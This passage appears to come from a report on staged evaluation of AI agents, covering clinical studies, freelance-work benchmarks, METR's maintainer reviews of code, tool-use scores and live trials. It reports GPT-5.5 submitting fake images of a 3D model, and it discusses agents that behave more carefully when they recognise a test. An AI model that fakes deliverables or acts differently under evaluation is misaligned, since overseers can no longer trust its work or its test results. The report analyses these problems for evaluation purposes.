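| Expected statements present | 95 of 109 | 87.2% | 80–92% |
| Citations correct | 194 of 257 | 75.5% | 70–80% |

The intervals use the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, and treat every response as independent. That makes them too narrow, because the 245 responses come from only 20 patients. If the agent misreads a scan and decides that a tumour has shrunk, it may then recommend the wrong drug, dose and date for the next scan, so that one mistake counts as several wrong responses.

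Statisticians correct for this with a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of responses per patient, about 12, and ρ measures how alike the responses for one patient are, usually from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). If ρ were 0.3, a value invented for illustration, the design effect would be about 4.4, and the 245 responses would carry as much information as 56 independent ones. The interval for the percentage of correct responses would widen from 87–94% to 81–96%. If ρ were 1, the study would in effect have 20 observations.

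Counting by response can also make harm look rarer than it would be for patients. Six responses, or 2.4% of the total, were harmful, but each patient receives a whole plan. The share of plans containing a harmful response could range from 5%, if all six went to one patient, to 30%, if they went to six different patients. A hospital would want the figure per patient, and 20 patients are too few to estimate a rare harm.

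The results come from one successful run per patient. When GPT-4's safeguards made it refuse a case, the researchers discarded that run and repeated the case until it answered. This is reasonable in a study of medical reasoning, but clinicians using the agent would have to deal with the refusals. To test tool use, the team also ran 300 variations of the cases, changing the patients' age, sex and origin. Performance depended mainly on how many tools a case needed and much less on these patient characteristics.

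The evaluation was only partly blinded, although the paper calls it blinded. According to the methods section, the investigators had not seen the agent's answers when they decided which tools and statements to expect. This valuable precaution stopped them from fitting their expectations to the answers, but they were not blinded when they assessed the results. The study also had no human comparison arm, so the agent's answers could not be hidden among doctors' answers, and nobody knows how many of the 109 expected statements an oncologist would have included.

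Ferber and colleagues reported the majority verdict and gave ties the worst available mark. With four judges, a 2–2 split therefore counted against the agent, which is suitably cautious. The rule is less cautious when opinions are more spread out. If two clinicians call a response correct, one wrong and one harmful, "correct" has the most votes. A hospital that adopts the method could require a discussion whenever a judge marks a response harmful. It should also publish the individual marks, because majority totals don't show how often the judges disagreed.

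GPT-4 alone gave only 30.3% of the expected statements, while the full agent gave 87.2%. Without tools, GPT-4 often responded that it couldn't solve the case, or guessed incorrectly whether the disease had progressed. This supports the premise that an agent needs correct evidence to give sound advice. Tools may improve judgement less on other tasks, because the researchers wrote cases that could hardly be solved without them.

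Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, found much smaller gains. Ferber also worked on this study. In simulated consultations with known diagnoses, Llama-4 was right 51.4% of the time by itself and 60.3% as part of an agent with medical instructions and tools. The difference was not statistically significant, and the agent processed more than 11 times as much text. One likely reason for the smaller gains is that a doctor can learn most of what matters in these consultations by asking questions, so web browsing and code add little.

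All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The version of GPT-4 in the oncology study dates from January 2024, so its scores are no guide to how well a current model would do. Later studies have used more cases, and some have involved real patients. In *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) list a decision-support system that experts assessed blind on 105 cases and a platform used prospectively with 3,804 patients. The platform matched patients to clinical trials, and two oncologists checked a sample of the matches. Lu, Li and colleagues conclude that such systems are technically feasible but have not yet been shown to benefit patients. They found none that regulators had cleared to make diagnoses on its own.

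### A hospital where text comparison failed

Xu, Pythoud and colleagues in Lausanne tested whether six open models could suggest diagnoses and treatments from the records of ten neurology patients. The models were small enough to run on the hospital's own computers, and the researchers tried to evaluate them without an expert panel.

The researchers first tried to compare the models' answers with the clinicians' notes using two kinds of text metric. One kind counts shared words and phrases, and the other converts each text into numbers that represent its meaning and measures how close the two sets of numbers are. Neither worked, because the clinicians had written very brief notes full of local abbreviations, while the models wrote at length in a different format. A model could suggest the right diagnosis and still share hardly any words with the note.

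The researchers therefore asked three board-certified clinicians to mark all six models independently on all ten cases. They marked each response from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including the accuracy and safety of the diagnosis and treatment. No model reached "satisfied" on any criterion, and most marks fell between "dissatisfied" and "neutral". The only significant difference between models was between Mistral-Small and Meditron3 on the accuracy of treatment. The clinicians' raw agreement was mostly between 70% and 90%. AC1 ranged from 0.60 to 0.89 for accuracy, safety and the relevance of suggested tests, but was less consistent for logical reasoning and overall quality.

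Text metrics can lead a hospital to choose the wrong model, even when the metrics agree. In the translation task, three automatic measures of meaning all ranked Phi4 first, but clinicians rated its translations only "neutral" and were satisfied with those of three other models.

Two clinicians judged discharge notes that models had rewritten for patients. They agreed closely on tone and ethics, but on safety their agreement, measured by AC1, was low or negative for several models. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues attribute this partly to lopsided marks. AC1 was designed to cope with lopsided marks, however, so the clinicians may really have disagreed about what was safe. If so, the hospital would need to agree on a definition of safety before using their marks to decide whether a model passes.

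The researchers used only ten cases, but they argue that recurring serious errors are enough to show that a model isn't ready. They are right, but ten good answers would not have been enough to approve a model. The result applies only to small models that received no worked examples and couldn't search for information.

### Agents against paid professionals

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare agents with professionals who do the same work. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the original briefs and files from real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data visualisations.

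| | GDPval (public set) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 220 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects in 23 categories |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Question for the judges | Which piece is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this, and is it at least as good as the human's work? |
| Is the source hidden? | Yes, imperfectly | No |
| Judges per piece | Three | Three, with a majority vote |
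| Average time per judgement | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
| Agreement between judges | 71% | 94.4% |

In the original GDPval results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 was the best-performing model. Professionals judged its work as good as or better than the human version in 47.6% of comparisons. Because this is less than half even with ties included, the model was still somewhat behind the professionals.

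Later GDPval scores are hard to compare with this one. Vellum, an AI software company, lists scores of 1853 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1824 for Claude Opus 5 on a variant called GDPval-AA, but these are points, not the share of tasks on which a model matched a professional. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of AI's energy use, kept the comparison with human work but replaced the experts with a model grader. Three such graders agreed with one another on 72–77% of comparisons, which is close to the 71% agreement between human experts but doesn't show whether the graders agree with experts. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and less often on work by OpenAI's strongest models. That grader was based on GPT-5, and models tend to favour their own output.

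Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index but dropped them because a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional, just as code can pass its tests and still be rejected by the project's maintainers. Judges instead decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work. They know which piece was made by a human, and their training covers common failings of AI work. This may help them spot real faults more quickly but may also make them harsher on agents.

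The 94.4% agreement between judges is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because almost every verdict was a rejection. The best agent in the original study completed only 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard, and two judges who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 94.2% of the time. The team's own checks are better evidence. The team reviewed every piece of AI work that judges had accepted, and re-examined 50 random comparisons without finding any good work that judges had wrongly rejected. With only 50 comparisons, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 5.8%.

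Acceptance rates have since risen quickly:

| Results published | Best agent | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The November figure comes from Anthropic's table, which lists about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

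Better models only partly explain the mid-2026 agents' scores. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the agents worked with a second agent that played a demanding client, opened the files and sent faulty work back. Claude Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, and the other models up to $50. A buyer with a smaller budget or simpler software would probably get a lower score.

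Judging will get harder as the agents' work improves. Mazeika and colleagues point out that their judges could work fast because early agents made glaring mistakes, such as delivering an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and they expect agreement to fall as the faults become subtler. High agreement will also be more informative, because less of it could be due to chance. If judges accept about 41% of the work, they would agree by chance only about 52% of the time, so agreement of 94% would be excellent.

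Model graders have not yet solved the problem. 新智元 reports that the Center for AI Safety calibrated an automatic grader on older agents and then tried it on newer ones. The grader ranked the newer agents in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's by about two and a half times. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. The flood agent could similarly attach a convincing map to advice that ignores it, so panellists need the underlying data and enough time to inspect it.

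The verdict also depends on whose standards the judges apply. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That is compatible with clients accepting 41% of the same model's freelance projects, because an employer and a one-off client want different things. An emergency service should therefore write down its own standard before it recruits a panel, and should not assume that a model with a high score on someone else's test would satisfy its coordinators.

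### Forecasts that events can check

Some judgements can be checked later against what happened. If the flood agent says at midnight that a street has a 70% chance of flooding by noon, the service can score the forecast at noon without a panel. It still needs human forecasts for comparison because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, even a perfect record means little if the questions are easy. The forecasting website Metaculus therefore puts the same questions to bots and to professional forecasters. On its questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas in spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion on a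 different set of questions. Results like these are good evidence about how well an agent estimates what will happen, which is part of planning a rescue, but weaker evidence about its decisions, because a decision changes what happens next. If the first boat goes to the care home and everyone there survives, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had gone to the people on the roofs.

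## Whether passing one stage predicts the next

Staged evaluation assumes that an agent's results at one stage help predict its results at the next. If they don't, the emergency service could test scene-fetching for months and learn nothing about the flood agent's advice. Researchers can check the assumption by grading the same agents, or the same pieces of work, at two levels.

Agents can keep the same ranking from one stage to the next even when their scores change. Suppose three agents score 95%, 90% and 85% on a test of tool use, and a panel then approves 50%, 40% and 30% of their advice. The tool test would have helped a service choose between the agents, because it ranked them in the same order as the panel did. But the service would have been badly wrong to expect the panel to approve 95% of the first agent's advice. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues,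 2026) proposes judging tests by their *predictive validity*, the correlation between agents' ranks on a test and their ranks on work outside it. A service that wants to know whether an agent is good enough also needs to know how far scores fall from one stage to the next.

### Code that passes its tests but not its review

Software provides some of the best evidence, because automatic tests and human reviewers can judge the same code. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a comparison based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of coding tasks from open-source projects. The benchmark counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of tests. In a real project, maintainers also read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it.

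METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 changes by people that the projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from people, though they may have recognised some old changes or guessed from the style.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR treated this as a measure of how inconsistent review is and divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. The automatic scores stay the same because every human change passed the tests.

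Acceptance was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automatic score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass, even allowing for their inconsistency.

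The adjustment depends on only 47 human changes. With a sample that small, the true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap is therefore real, but its size is uncertain. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good work but never accept bad work. If they accept some bad work, the adjusted scores are too high.

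The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so the difference may reflect that person's standards as much as the project's.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the original problem. The last two are real faults rather than matters of taste, and the tests missed them. The reasons also show progress that the acceptance rate doesn't capture. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes at only a slightly higher rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of Opus 4's unsuccessful changes passed the tests and were rejected only for code quality.

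METR's estimates of *time horizons* suggest that rankings can change too. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
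| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first on both measures, but GPT-5 drops from second to joint last. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Claude models'. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

Failing the tests predicted the maintainers' verdict better than passing them did. METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes from 27 tasks and found only one task on which the tests had rejected valid work. METR didn't choose these changes at random, and with so few tasks the true rate of wrongful rejection could be nearly 20%. Still, a developer who discards failed changes would probably lose little good work.

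METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review. Better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

A smaller 2025 study had similar results. In METR's *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as they stood. They estimated that the four would take a person an average of 26 minutes each to fix.

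The study also found that the tests predicted whether a change's core function was correct, but not its other qualities. The core function was wrong in all 11 changes that had failed and in one of the four that had passed. Poor formatting, weak documentation and missing tests were about as common in both groups. Likewise, a program that checks the date and coordinates on the flood agent's map would be a poor guide to whether a tired coordinator can read it.

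### Tool scores and correct answers

Tests of tool calls are further still from the final decision than tests of finished code. On ThinkGeo, as mentioned earlier, GPT-4o used its tools correctly on most steps but answered few questions correctly. Using the published scores of several benchmarks, Angelidis and colleagues also calculated whether models with better tool scores gave better answers:

| Benchmark | Models | Tool score | Rank correlation with correct answers |
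|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkGeo, all final answers | 11 | Right tool at each step | 0.40 |
| ThinkGeo, image-grounded answers | 11 | Right tool at each step | 0.69 |
| OpenEarthAgent | 9 | Right tool at each step | 0.70 |
| OpenEarthAgent | 9 | Right argument values | 0.85 |
| Earth-Bench | 13 | Expected tools used, in any order | 0.68–0.78 |
| DORA | 13 | Expected tools used, in any order | 0.76 |

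The DORA figure comes from scores that the paper reproduces without calculating the correlation. Only the first correlation, 0.40, is not statistically significant.

That one result doesn't show that tool use is unimportant, because the 11 models' answer scores on ThinkGeo ranged only from 3.3% to 9.8%, which left little difference to predict. Still, a version of GPT-4 had the best tool accuracy, 74.1%, but answered only 5.2% of questions correctly. A Claude Sonnet model chose the right tool 27.3% of the time and never supplied the right arguments, yet it had the second-best answer score, 9.0%.

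Across the table, models that use tools better tend to answer better. This may be partly because stronger models are better at both, so the correlations don't show that improving an agent's tool use would improve its answers. In a more direct test on DORA, researchers told three agents which tools to call and in what order. The share of runs that exactly matched the expert's tool sequence rose by 26 to 29 percentage points, but the share of correct answers rose by only 1.1 to 4.4 points.

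Gemini 3.0 Flash, the best agent on DORA, answered 18.6% of questions correctly without tools and 53.7% with them. Telling it the right order for the tools added about two points. Its score was still far below the 80.5% mentioned earlier for the expert's complete sequence, which had the right inputs as well as the right order.

The model did badly on DORA without tools, so good tool use was close to necessary. Knowing the right order of tools was far from enough, because the agents also had to pass the right data from one tool to the next. Using the wrong intermediate map caused 38.5% of all errors.

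Correct tool use seems less necessary on Earth-Bench because its questions are multiple choice and can be guessed. LLaMA-4, which almost never supplied correct tool inputs, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, which supplied them 26.6% of the time. To find out whether tool use matters for its own work, the service should ask for figures that are hard to guess, such as the flooded area in square kilometres.

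Which tool score the service uses also matters. On OpenEarthAgent, the accuracy of arguments predicted answers better than the choice of tool did. *TerraBench* (2026), a test of agents that work with climate and other Earth-system data, found the reverse. Choosing the right tool had a correlation of 0.36 with correct numerical answers, compared with 0.19 for the accuracy of arguments. These are ordinary correlations between scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the rank correlations in the table, but we can still compare which measure predicted answers better on each test.

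A count of completed tasks can be worse than either. On Geo-OLM, another benchmark in the re-analysis, the agent framework Magentic completed 79.7% of tasks, but only 25.4% of its tool calls were correct. It would probably have passed a gate based on completion, but would have failed one based on correct calls.

Tool scores also become less useful as jobs get longer. The expert's sequence beat the best of five agents by 7 points on DORA tasks that needed two or three tool calls, and by 56 points on tasks that needed 11 or more. Passing a test of two-step tasks is therefore weak evidence that the flood agent can handle a request that takes a dozen steps.

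One cause is that early mistakes lead to later ones. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) separates this effect from the difficulty of handling a long record. Evaluators score each call twice, first with a correct record of the earlier steps and then with the agent's own record, including its mistakes. If the agent does much better with the correct record, its earlier mistakes are causing later ones, but if it does badly even with the correct record, it has trouble with long records. The emergency service could do the same by replacing a wrong scene with the right one halfway through a task and checking whether the agent recovers.

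### Exams, consultations and whole workflows

Prediction gets harder when the next stage requires a different skill. An exam question supplies all the relevant facts, which a doctor would have to find. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) turned 215 questions from a US medical licensing exam into simulated consultations. The agent being tested played the doctor, and another language model played the patient. Within a limit of 20 exchanges, the agent could question the patient and order tests before giving its diagnosis.

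Models' scores on the original exam questions only weakly predicted their accuracy in the consultations. Some models' accuracy fell to less than a tenth of their exam score. An exam question supplies all the relevant facts, whereas GPT-4 uncovered 67% of them on average in the consultations. It uncovered 72% when its diagnosis was right and 63% when it was wrong, so missing facts were probably one cause of its errors but not the only one. Cutting the limit from 20 exchanges to 10 lowered its accuracy from 52% to 25%.

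Rankings were much more consistent between two sets of consultations. Schmidgall and colleagues also tested the 11 models on consultations based on real hospital records, and the published scores for the two sets have a rank correlation of about 0.73. The facts came from different sources, but the agents had to do the same kind of work. This suggests that an early test predicts a later stage better if it requires similar work. For the flood agent, an invented flood in which reports arrive one at a time would probably be a better guide than a written exam about rescue priorities.

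Three clinicians rated the simulated patients 6.7 out of 10 for realism, so a model may do better or worse with real people. The study appeared in April 2026, but its best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now more than two years old. Newer models' performance may drop much less from exam to consultation.

Even within a single job, good work at one step may not lead to good work at the next. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repeat parts of a published study of eye disease. They assessed five stages: proposing research questions, planning the analysis, selecting the patients' data, running the statistics and writing up the results. In nine of the 27 runs, the agent wrote its own plan and then carried it out.

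All nine plans chose suitable statistical methods, but the two best plans led to the worst results. One called for measuring vision on a continuous scale, but the agent's code put it into categories and crashed. The other explicitly left the number of injections out of the main model, but the code included it. This changed a key estimate, the link between a patient's starting vision and later good vision, from 1.43 to 1.33. One of the least detailed plans led to the most accurate selection of data.

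These runs show that a reviewer who approves a plan can't assume that the agent will follow it. They don't prove that planning and coding are unrelated, because the study covered one agent, one dataset and only nine plans, all of them at least adequate. Wu and colleagues conclude only that the two didn't vary together in this small sample.

The same problem appeared when the researchers gave the agent a detailed plan in nine further runs, eight of which finished. The agent copied the plan's structure well, and seven runs selected the right number of cases, a clear improvement. But all eight included the injection count, which the plan had told the agent to leave out. In four of the eight, the key estimate fell to between 1.22 and 1.26.

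Checking whether repeated runs agreed would not have revealed all the mistakes. In seven of the nine runs with its own plan, the agent left out 184 of the 5,978 eyes in the original analysis, because its code used "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to" or made a similar boundary error.

The final stage could hide earlier errors. The agent's summaries nearly always matched its own output, so they would usually have passed a check against it. But in one run, faulty code reversed a result, and the agent confidently explained why patients with better vision at the start kept good vision for less time. Good results didn't guarantee a good summary either. In another run, the agent got the key estimate almost exactly right but then claimed a benefit for one drug that the original study had not found.

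Kosmos, an agent that analyses data and reads scientific papers for up to 12 hours, shows a similar difference within finished reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists to check them. The scientists didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The paper gives percentages, from which the counts follow:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
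|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

A buyer who checked only Kosmos's data analysis would have expected much better interpretations than it produced. Mitchener and colleagues, who built Kosmos, suggest that it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically important ones.

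Some of the drop could come from false premises rather than faulty reasoning. Suppose each interpretation relies on one data result and one finding from the literature, and their errors are independent. Both would be correct about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821), so even perfect reasoning would start from a false premise about 30% of the time. With only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy could be anywhere from 36% to 77%, a range that includes 70%.

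### Agents that recognise a test

Comparisons between stages also assume that an agent works the same way at each one, which may not be true if it can tell a test from real work. Test tasks often have invented names, tidy files and unusually complete instructions, and an agent might have learned in training to be more careful when it sees them. If the flood agent double-checked image dates only when the valley had an obviously fictional name, it would look safer in tests than it was in a real flood. The opposite is also possible, because an agent that believes a request is an exercise might accept a risk it would otherwise avoid.

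Harder tests wouldn't solve this problem. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test may recognise a harder one too, pass it, and still behave badly afterwards.

An agent may also recognise the material and use what it remembers or can look up. In METR's 2025 study, the agent found the original human solution online in several runs, which METR excluded. In 2026, Wu and colleagues checked for a similar problem by asking their model about the eye study in separate sessions, without giving it any files. The model could retrieve the published results, including the 5,978 eyes and the estimate of 1.43, but not the variable names or the original code. It evidently wasn't copying those results when it did the analysis itself, since it reported 5,794 eyes in most of the runs where it used its own plan, and an estimate of 1.33 in one of them.

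That is good evidence that the scores in this study reflect the agent's own work. It doesn't show whether the model detected that it was being tested, or whether it would have been more or less careful with a hospital's unpublished data.

The emergency service could look for such differences by giving the agent two versions of the same flood, one labelled as an exercise and one written like an ordinary request from a coordinator, and repeating each enough times to allow for chance. It should compare how the agent works as well as what it concludes, for example how often it checks the image date or refers a case to a person. If the agent behaves differently in the two versions, the test scores are a poor guide to live work. If it doesn't, the service can trust the scores somewhat more, but the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

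### Early stages as a screen

Early stages are worth running if they remove weak agents cheaply or rank the rest in roughly the right order, even if they don't predict later scores accurately.

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence for this view. The researchers tried to predict 14 models' scores on four agent benchmarks, including GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, from the models' answers to short questions on skills such as reasoning, coding and tool calling. For each benchmark, they selected about 100 questions on which models' results tracked their benchmark scores, then fitted a formula to predict the score from the answers. They tested the formula by leaving out one model at a time, fitting it to the others and predicting the missing model's score.

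The predictions were off by less than 4 percentage points on average, and their rank correlation with the real scores was above 0.80. Given two models, the method picked the better one about 85% of the time. It cost less than 1% as much as running the agent benchmarks. A developer with 20 versions of an agent could reasonably use such questions to decide which five to test in full.

But the method works partly because Song and colleagues chose questions that predict a particular benchmark. The questions in an off-the-shelf tool-calling test were not chosen this way. To build its own version, the emergency service would need about a dozen models that a panel had already assessed, which it probably doesn't have. PACE was also built to predict another automatic score. It can predict how many SWE-bench Verified tasks a model will solve, but METR's maintainers rejected many of the solutions that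 the benchmark counted as correct.

Good predictions at each step don't guarantee a good prediction across several. If stage A has a correlation of *r* with stage B, and stage B has a correlation of *s* with stage C, the lowest possible correlation between A and C is:

*rs* − √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²))

If both correlations are 0.8, the lowest possible correlation between tool scores and panel verdicts is 0.64 − 0.36, or 0.28. The true figure could be much higher, but the service can't infer it from the other two correlations and has to compare tool scores with panel verdicts directly.

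Early tests are also better at finding weak agents than at choosing between strong ones. Across all 13 agents on DORA, the rank correlation between using the expected tools and answering correctly was 0.76. Among the six best agents it was only about 0.26. Six agents are too few for a precise figure, and their answer scores were within 2.6 points of one another, so their order may be mostly chance. But a service is in the same position after a successful gate, when the remaining agents have similar scores and the test that removed the weak ones can't do much to separate them.

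Rankings can also change when the type of task stays the same. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports on a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. Teams could see their scores on public tasks, and the organisers later tested the agents on hidden ones. For planning, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams had a correlation of 0.69, though average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. For carrying out the plans, the correlation among 13 teams was −0.13. With so few teams, the true figure could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. The result is only suggestive, but it is a reason for the service to keep some tasks hidden from developers before it compares one stage with another.

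METR's figures show that a test can be a useful screen but a poor final check. If models wrote 100 changes, maintainers without tests would have to read all of them to find the 23 they would accept. If they read only the changes that passed the tests, they would read 58 and accept about 40% of those. The screen saves 42 reviews and loses few good changes, but most of the changes that pass are still not good enough to merge. The service could expect a similar benefit from checking the flood agent's maps by program first, provided an analyst still looks at every map that passes.

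Some qualities need their own test, no matter how well the screening stage works. For example, an agent's accuracy on solvable tasks poorly predicts whether it will decline unsolvable ones.

If the panel sees only agents that passed the tool test, the service will never find out whether the test removed one with excellent judgement. The oncology study mentioned earlier had this problem, because no panel marked the treatment advice of the two models that failed at tool use. The service could ask its panel to assess a few failed agents on invented floods, using vetted scenes so that their poor tool use doesn't affect the advice. If the panel likes the advice, the service may be able to repair the agent's tools instead of rejecting the agent.

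## Past cases, shadow runs and supervised live use

Most of the tests described so far use tasks that somebody selected and tidied in advance. During a real flood, nobody prepares the requests, satellite images may arrive late, and people act on what the agent tells them.

### What real cases change

The first difference is the mix of cases. Suppose the flood agent measures water correctly in 90% of clear scenes and 50% of cloudy ones. If a tenth of a benchmark's scenes are cloudy, the agent scores 86%. In a storm, when 70% of scenes might be cloudy, it would score 62%. Qi and colleagues write that a benchmark score predicts live performance only if the benchmark and the live work contain similar cases in similar proportions. They add that benchmarks often omit rare but serious events, such as one failed tool causing others to fail. Evaluators can give these events extra weight, but the score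 then no longer estimates average performance.

Real requests can also be misleading. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text, at a clinic in Boston. The study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Two patients who had booked for eligible complaints wanted to discuss an excluded one, which the researchers learned only during the chat.

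Data may arrive late or not at all. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a study of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians wrote up a visit after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the tool's advice could come too late.

Live use also puts systems under time pressure. Penda's staff had tested AI Consult extensively, but they didn't discover until they watched clinicians at work that it slowed down badly when many people used it at once. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. AMIE had a similar problem after 50 patients, and the team switched to a faster model halfway through the study.

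### A protocol with five steps

Angelidis and colleagues propose five steps for introducing satellite agents into crisis work. The measures and conditions below come from their proposal, but each emergency service sets its own pass marks. The last column lists errors that each step can reveal for the first time.

| Step | What the service measures | Condition for moving on | Errors it can first reveal |
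|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Accuracy, pass^k, abstention, calibration and cost per correct answer | Stable pass^k, and abstention above the service's threshold | Wrong tool calls, inconsistent runs, answers to unanswerable questions |
| Replay of archived emergencies | Agreement with the products analysts delivered, evidence validity, time taken | Results within the service's quality tolerance | Misread requests, poor handling of incomplete imagery |
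| Shadow run | Agreement with analysts during live events, useful abstention, analyst time saved | Good results across different types of event | Failures caused by late data, overloaded systems or unfamiliar events |
| Supervised use | Share of products rejected by quality control, effort spent on corrections | Few rejections over a set period | Output that people misread, ignore or trust too much |
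| Conditional use for low-consequence sub-tasks | Continuous monitoring for changes in performance | None, and the service withdraws permission if performance drifts | Gradual decline in work that nobody routinely reviews |

*Evidence validity* is the share of the agent's claims that are confirmed when someone repeats the analysis it cited as evidence. If the flood agent reports 14 square kilometres of water, it must also supply the scene, date, tool and settings, so that an analyst or a program can repeat the measurement and check whether the result is within tolerance.

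Analyst time saved is one of the measures for the shadow run, but if nobody uses the agent's output, the service can only estimate it.

The last step covers work such as screening images for cloud, where mistakes do little harm and are quickly noticed. Reaching it allows an agent to screen images unsupervised, but not to direct boats.

Angelidis and colleagues found no published replay or shadow study of an agent for satellite data. They also concluded that no such agent had passed even the first gate, because none of the twelve benchmarks they examined reported both pass^k and abstention. Some agents may not have been tested against it. One benchmark, GeoNatureAgent, ran its tasks three times and included unanswerable requests, so its developers could probably calculate pass^3 from results they already have. Emergency services may also have run trials without publishing them, but a buyer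 can't rely on those. Angelidis and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports only assistive roles, such as finding scenes and drafting maps for an analyst to edit.

### Where live evidence exists

Medicine has better evidence from live use, although much of it concerns systems that aren't agents in the strict sense. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, distinguishes an agent from a chatbot by its repeated cycle of acting, observing the result and revising its plan. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, use a looser definition that includes any system that keeps track of a task across several steps. Even with this looser definition, they found research still concentrated in benchmarks and controlled settings.

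Three systems with published studies of how people used them differ as follows:

| System | What it did | Model | Agent in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult in Nairobi | Checked clinicians' notes and raised alerts | GPT-4o | No. Each check was a single request to the model |
| AMIE in Boston | Interviewed patients before appointments | Gemini 2.5 Pro, later Flash | Partly. It pursued a goal over many turns, but by asking questions rather than calling tools |
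| Chatbots in an Oxford experiment | Advised people on written medical scenarios | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | No. They replied to users' messages |

All these models are out of date as of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The studies still show what replay, shadow runs and supervised use can reveal, and what can go wrong with each.

### Replaying past emergencies

Public archives of past emergencies contain the dated requests, the images available at the time and the maps that analysts delivered. An emergency service can therefore give the agent an old request and compare its map with the analysts' map, without putting anyone at risk.

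The original map may be wrong, though. Suppose it covers 1,000 houses and mislabels 100 of them because the analyst mistook shadows for water. An agent that labels every house correctly would agree with the map on only 90% of the houses, while one that makes the same 100 mistakes would agree on all of them. The service should check a sample of the disagreements against a later ground survey, or ask an analyst to settle them without knowing which map came from the agent. It should also check some of the houses on which the two maps agree, since both may be wrong.

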